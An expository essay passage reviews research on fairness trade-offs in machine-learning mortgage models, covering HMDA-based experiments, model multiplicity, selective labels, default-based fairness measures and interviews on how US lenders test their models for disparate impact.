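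The Black denial rate also doesn't compare Black applicants with White applicants. A model that refuses 60% of Black and 40% of White applicants looks worse on this axis than one that refuses 50% and 20%, even though the second has the wider racial gap. A lender could lower the rate by approving more people of every race. The decision tree may refuse more Black applicants than logistic regression because it refuses more people overall, and the chart can't rule this out.

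The axes conflict more deeply in how they treat the lenders' 2011 decisions. One axis assumes that the lenders were always right. If they were, a perfect model would refuse 71% of Black applicants, as the lenders did in the sample, and every one of those refusals would prevent a default. Yet Lee and Floridi count refusals as harmful on the other axis, partly because they suspect that the lenders were biased. They note that the denial rate does not use the assumption of perfect lenders, which keeps the arithmetic consistent but does not resolve this conflict. Treating the lenders' decisions as correct also builds in part of the trade-off, since any model that agrees closely enough with the lenders must have a Black denial rate near 71%.

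Lee and Floridi acknowledge that their assumptions are rough, calling them "mutable and removable", and present the case as a demonstration. A lender with data on defaults, credit histories and profits could use better measures, and they mention the gap between Black and White approval rates as an alternative to the denial rate. This defends the method well, but it is a weaker defense of their claim that the chart shows a lender things that fairness tests cannot, because one axis is accuracy and the other is half of a demographic parity test. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) likewise observes that accuracy and fairness measures could express the same trade-off, though it accepts that inequality is about more than an algorithm's outputs. It also objects that the later, more formal version of the procedure does not establish which trade-off a lender should make.

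### The same experiment on 2021 data

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 2021 HMDA data in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They used the same five models, the same sampling method and nearly the same assumptions. Most of the researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the groups suing the CFPB over Regulation B.

They also tested the models against the standard fairness definitions. These are the gaps between White and Black applicants for two of the models, in percentage points:

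| Measure | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 6 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 43 |
| Equalized odds, as printed | 6 | 24 |
| Equalized odds, by the stated formula | 8 | 33.5 |
| Predictive parity | 18 | 3 |
| Positive class balance | 2 | 13 |
| Negative class balance | 2 | 18 |

Samad and colleagues say they calculated equalized odds by averaging the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. But their equalized odds column repeats the equal opportunity column for all five models. The corrected figures above assume that the equal opportunity column gives the size of the gap in true positive rates.

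After the correction, the overall pattern still matches 2011, with the random forest showing larger gaps than logistic regression on every measure except predictive parity. The table has no minus signs, so it is less clear which group the gaps hurt. Samad and colleagues interpret the 43-point gap as a disadvantage for White applicants, which is hard to reconcile with the random forest's high denial rate for Black applicants.

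A different measure can reverse the ranking of the models. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) compares four models on HMDA data and finds that the random forest has the smallest difference in prediction error between two groups. It warns against taking this as evidence that the model is fair.

On the trade-off chart for the 2021 data, the random forest without race had the highest expected value, with a median accuracy just above 67%, but also a high Black denial rate. Naive Bayes was the least accurate model, but its Black denial rate was lower than the random forest's even without race, and was the lowest of any model with race included. The random forest had done better than Naive Bayes on both axes in 2011, but in 2021 there was a trade-off between them. Adding race generally lowered Black denial rates in 2021, whereas it had tended to raise them in 2011.

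Samad and colleagues conclude that the framework is robust. The procedure worked on new data, but two of the main findings from 2011 did not carry over. A lender that avoided naive Bayes because of the first experiment would have ruled out a model that refused relatively few Black applicants in the second. However, the lender could not lawfully have used the version with the lowest refusal rate for Black applicants.

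Two other steps in the repetition are doubtful. Samad and colleagues sometimes describe an increase in accuracy from adding race as an increase in fairness, but greater accuracy does not imply greater fairness. They also start from a formula for expected value that subtracts the losses on defaulted loans, then say that their assumptions reduce it to accuracy times the amount repaid. That holds only if defaults cost the lender nothing. If a default loses the whole loan, the expected value of a model with 67% accuracy under their formula is $340 million instead of $670 million, and the dollar gaps between models double.

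They propose comparing types of model early in development as a first search for a less discriminatory algorithm. They call this a "horizontal" search, in contrast to a "vertical" search among versions of one type. A small lender could afford the horizontal search, but it covers only one version of each type.

### Why five models cannot prove a trade-off

For most prediction tasks, a developer can train many models that are about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Of two models that are both 67% accurate, one may refuse many more Black applicants than the other. The trade-off between the decision tree and logistic regression was specific to those two models. A tree with a different depth or approval cutoff might have matched the first tree's accuracy and refused fewer Black applicants.

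Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when a trade-off is mathematically unavoidable. Their result can be applied to the 2011 sample, where a model that copied every lender's decision would have a 23-point gap in approval rates (52% against 29%). Closing the gap with the fewest changed decisions would mean approving another 23% of the 9,350 Black applicants, or about 2,150 people. The model would then disagree with the lenders on 2,150 of 100,000 decisions, for an accuracy of about 97.8%. For any model less accurate than that, there is a set of decisions that is at least as accurate and has equal approval rates.

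Real models are far from 97.8%, so a lender cannot use this limit to excuse a racial gap. But the calculation relies on knowing the right answers in advance. Laufer and colleagues stress that a fairer set of decisions may exist even if no one can train a model to produce it.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. They specify projected performance because almost anyone can beat a model on old data by memorizing the answers. Under this definition, logistic regression would not count as a less discriminatory alternative to the decision tree if the tree's small lead in accuracy is real, though it might under the looser rule of one or two percentage points. They add that comparisons between different types of model are harder to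 judge, because a complex model is more likely to fit quirks of its training data. Testing on separate data, as both mortgage experiments did, reduces this problem.

How much a lender can gain in practice depends on the data and the search method. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained three types of model thousands of times on several datasets, including New York mortgage applications from 2017. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst versions of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The main exception was the random forest on the mortgage data, where choosing the version with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points. The researchers trained on samples of only 3,000 records and expect less variation with the larger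 datasets lenders use.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that picking at random among nearly equally accurate models gives much less fair results than searching for the fairest one. On two of their three datasets, they could remove the gap in selection rates while losing less than half a point of accuracy. But they did this by changing individual predictions according to group membership, and legal scholars disagree about whether a lender may use protected characteristics this way.

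Simple retraining avoids that legal question but may achieve less. Laufer and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model on census income data and kept the one with the smallest gap. On new data, this reduced the gap by about one point for a random forest and by 4.5 points for a decision tree. The random forest also became slightly more useful to the firm. On a smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction.

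Trying one version of each model type was not enough to find out whether a better model existed for the 2011 sample. Lee and Floridi say that a lender can add any model to the chart. Adding more versions need not be expensive. In tests by Hays and colleagues, retraining brought very little further improvement after about 60 models, and each model cost roughly $0.00004 to train.

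## What loan records and interviews with lenders show

The 2011 experiment had no repayment data, and repayment records would have filled only part of the gap because they exist only for applicants who received loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome a model tries to predict.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to test a model's fairness only on loans that lenders approved. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that this can be highly misleading. Suppose two groups each include 100 people who would repay, and past lenders approved 90 of them in the first group and 60 in the second. A new model that copies those decisions will approve every good borrower in the repayment records, so it will seem to satisfy equal opportunity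 perfectly. But it will refuse 10 creditworthy people in the first group and 40 in the second.

The lender can instead predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Coston and colleagues do this by assuming that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. That assumption fails if loan officers acted on something not in the records, such as a conversation about an insecure job.

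### A study of 212 million applications

Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) partly worked around the problem in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They took a confidential version of the HMDA data, covering about 212 million applications from 2004 to 2023, and matched 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021 to the records of companies that collect mortgage payments. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

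They applied six definitions of fairness, with these results for Black and White applicants:

| Definition | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rates | Lower for Black applicants, but above 80% of the White rate in recent years |
| Predictive parity | Defaults among approved borrowers | 8.3% of Black and 2.3% of White borrowers |
| Marginal outcome test | Defaults among borderline borrowers | Higher among Black borrowers |
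| Equalized odds | Approvals among people who later repaid, and among people who later defaulted | Lower for Black applicants who repaid, about equal for defaulters |
| Demographic parity with controls | Denial rates among applicants with similar finances | Higher for Black applicants |
| Representativeness | Share of approvals against share of the applicants with the lowest predicted risk | Black applicants slightly overrepresented |

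The approval ratio has improved since 2011, when a reweighted estimate for Lee and Floridi's sample put it at roughly 73%. It has stayed above 80% only since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on disparate impact, but the timing alone does not show that the ruling caused the change.

A single cutoff can produce different default rates when the groups' risks differ, so the difference in default rates does not show that lenders hold Black applicants to a lower standard. Economists therefore prefer to compare applicants who only just qualified.

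To find borderline applicants, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had applied to several lenders, because someone who is approved once and refused once for nearly the same application is probably close to the borderline. HMDA data do not identify applicants, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group nearly identical applications. To check the groups, they measured how often two approved applications in the same group both led to loans. This would usually happen if the applications came from different people, but one person cannot take out two first mortgages on the same property. They estimate that more than 92% of the groups come from a single applicant.

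If all lenders used one cutoff for everyone, borderline Black and White borrowers should default equally often. Borderline Black borrowers defaulted more often, which suggests that lenders' standards for them were, if anything, slightly lower. Elzayn and colleagues offer several possible reasons: lenders or public programs may be trying to approve more minority borrowers, lenders' models may understate Black applicants' risk, or lenders may care about things other than default, such as a loan's profitability.

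Lenders' cutoffs also differ, which makes the test less precise. If one lender refuses applicants above a 5% risk of default and another refuses those above 10%, applicants between the two cutoffs are refused by the first and approved by the second. Black applicants in that range could average an 8% risk and White applicants 7% without any lender treating the two groups differently.

### Creditworthy people whom lenders refused

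Multiple applications also reveal some mistaken refusals, because a person refused by one lender may have repaid another. Among people who applied more than once, got a loan and did not default, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than White applicants to have had every application approved. Their rate was closer to that of White applicants who defaulted than to that of those who repaid. Among defaulters, about 15% of each group had received only approvals.

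This is the strongest evidence in the study that creditworthy Black applicants have a harder time getting a mortgage. But it leaves out applicants whom every lender refused, so it can't show how many creditworthy people went without a loan.

It also does not prove unequal treatment. In an example from Elzayn and colleagues' appendix, a lender that applies the same risk cutoff to both groups refuses 2/7 (29%) of those who would repay in a safer group and 5/11 (45%) in a riskier one. The appendix gives the first figure as 1/7, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the argument.

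The researchers then compared applicants with similar finances, first controlling for income, the loan's size and purpose, and whether there was a co-applicant. For applications from 2018 onward, they could also control for credit score, the length of the loan, the loan's size relative to the home's value, and the applicant's debts relative to income. Finally, they added the recommendation of the automated underwriting system, which is software that predicts default. It usually comes from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

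Black applicants were more likely to be refused in every version of the analysis, but the gap tended to shrink as the researchers added controls. Their largest estimate of the gap was more than six times the smallest.

Lenders may be ignoring race and using financial information that the researchers don't have, in which case better data would shrink the gap further. Or some of the controls may hide discrimination. Controlling for the property's county, for example, shrinks the gap, but refusing people because of their neighborhood is generally illegal. Controlling for loan type would also hide any steering of Black customers toward FHA-insured loans. Which controls are legitimate depends on which reasons for refusing someone are acceptable, and more data would not settle that.

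### Models that understate Black applicants' risk

Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at every credit score. Elzayn and colleagues then trained a machine learning model on many more inputs, excluding race, and it underestimated Black borrowers' risk about as much as credit scores did.

Lee and Floridi had left open whether lending records overstate or understate this risk. Among people who got loans, the evidence now suggests that the records understate it. The default gap also widened during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Both findings fit Lee and Floridi's suggestion that discrimination by employers makes Black applicants' incomes less secure. But Elzayn and colleagues did not measure job losses, and they can't tell whether the pattern would hold among refused applicants. The result also doesn't mean that race itself causes default.

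This makes it harder to use the Black denial rate as a measure of harm. A lender that lowers the rate may be correcting unjust refusals, or it may be approving people whose risk its model already understates, some of whom will lose their homes. Adding race to the model is illegal, and although it would correct the average error, it would also raise the predicted risk of Black applicants with secure jobs. These problems strengthen the case for Lee and Floridi's proposal to measure income volatility directly.

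The study supports Lee and Floridi's claim that a single test of fairness can mislead. A regulator who looked only at defaults among borderline applicants would worry about lenient treatment of Black applicants, while one who looked only at people who repaid would worry about harsh treatment. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether unfair lending decisions cause the disparities, and they do not examine interest rates or anything that discourages people from applying.

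Their ranking of 40 states gives some support to judging fairness by comparison. No state ranks in the top ten on all six measures, but California does better than Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma on every one. One state can therefore clearly outrank another even when the definitions of fairness conflict. However, the ranking appears to count any shift in Black applicants' favor as an improvement, so the higher-ranked state is not always closer to equal treatment.

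### Machine learning with real defaults

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional models with machine learning models for predicting default, which is closer to what Lee and Floridi wanted to do. They used about 9.4 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within three years, according to their 2023 slides. None of the models in the main comparison used race.

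Replacing logistic regression with a random forest lowered the predicted risk of about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the researchers' summary, *Predictably unequal?*. They then put these predictions into an economic model of competing lenders, in which machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups. But it also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, the researchers wrote in a VoxEU column about an earlier draft.

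Lee and Floridi assume that Black and White borrowers get the same terms, so their chart could not have shown this combination. A lender using the chart might see that a random forest approves more Black applicants and miss the higher interest rates that some of them would pay.

The published article also explains the racial differences differently from the 2017 draft, which Lee and Floridi cite as evidence that some algorithms can work out an applicant's race from other inputs. The article attributes the changes in interest rates mainly to the greater flexibility of machine learning. Suppose the risk of default rises faster as a borrower's debts grow. A straight-line model will understate the risk of people with very large debts and overstate the risk of people in the middle. A flexible model corrects both errors, so a group with more people at the extremes will look riskier than it did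 under the straight-line model, even if race has no bearing on default.

To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues first added race to the logistic regression and then switched to a random forest that also used race. If the random forest's advantage came from inferring race, the first step should have produced most of the improvement. It produced 2% to 8% of it, depending on the performance measure.

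Like Lee and Floridi's test with race as an input, this one relies on overall performance, which can miss effects on a small group. The finding about interest rates is therefore the better evidence for flexibility. All the results come from people who got loans, so the predicted gains for people lenders currently refuse are less certain.

If flexibility is the main cause, removing proxies for race will do little to reduce the disparity. The lender would have to decide whether more accurate predictions and wider access justify larger differences in price, and Lee and Floridi want lenders to make this kind of choice openly.

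### How lenders test their models

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how US financial institutions handle such choices. They recruited participants largely through their own contacts and referrals, and spoke to nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. Participants may also have made their employers sound better than they are or left out legally sensitive details. The interviews are good evidence that certain practices exist, but not of how common they are. They cover consumer credit in general and took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

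Every participant who worked at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. These teams usually begin with a model's inputs. Some teams sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Red inputs are banned, and yellow ones need further analysis because they may be proxies for protected characteristics.

Higher-risk models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, also go through a disparate impact test. Common measures include the ratio of two groups' approval rates and the difference between their average scores. Mortgage lenders can ask applicants their race, but other lenders usually estimate it from surnames and addresses.

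One lawyer described a different test, in which the institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap, the institution considers it low-risk. A model could pass by reproducing any inequality already in the records.

When a model fails, most lenders in the study look for a less discriminatory algorithm by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several participants considered this method outdated. A flexible model can often recover the removed information from its other inputs.

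A few participants said their firms search much more broadly, building thousands of models with different designs and choosing the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. This takes advantage of model multiplicity, which Lee and Floridi could not do with five models. Coston and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, because lenders find it easier to say how much performance they can give up than how large a racial gap is acceptable. On a real credit dataset, they found a model with smaller disparities than the one they started from.

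### Who sees the trade-off and who decides

Lee and Floridi leave the final choice to the lender, so their method protects applicants only if the lender weighs the trade-off fairly. The interviews give reasons to doubt that lenders will do so.

At many institutions, the people who build models are not allowed to see data on race, because lawyers worry that using it during development would count as disparate treatment. A separate team tests the models for bias. According to one engineer, the builders at their firm were not allowed to see the results and "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. These builders could not draw Lee and Floridi's chart, because they would lack the figures for one of its axes. Another institution lets builders use an automatic bias estimator but limits how many times they can run it, so that they can't work out applicants' race by trial and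 error.

Some firms compromise by keeping race out of training but using it afterward to choose among the finished models, and their lawyers accept this. Lee and Floridi's method would work the same way.

Even where the trade-off is visible, the fair lending team can only advise. Executives may reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. They also decide, usually case by case, how much performance the firm can give up. Some firms accept no loss. One vendor recalled modelers arguing that a difference of 0.000001 in a standard performance score was meaningful.

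Another participant pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. A firm that accepts this loss for convenience but refuses a smaller one to reduce a racial gap is aware of the trade-off and gives fairness very little weight.

Lee and Floridi also hope their comparisons will inform regulators. Lenders already do something similar when a model has a disparate impact, often preparing a memo for regulators that lists the model's inputs and performance, any fairer alternatives they found and the reasons for rejecting them. Participants said writing the memo could become a way to defend a decision the firm had already made. But the prospect of an examination also gave fair lending teams their main leverage. One lawyer said their institution searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than for fear of a lawsuit.
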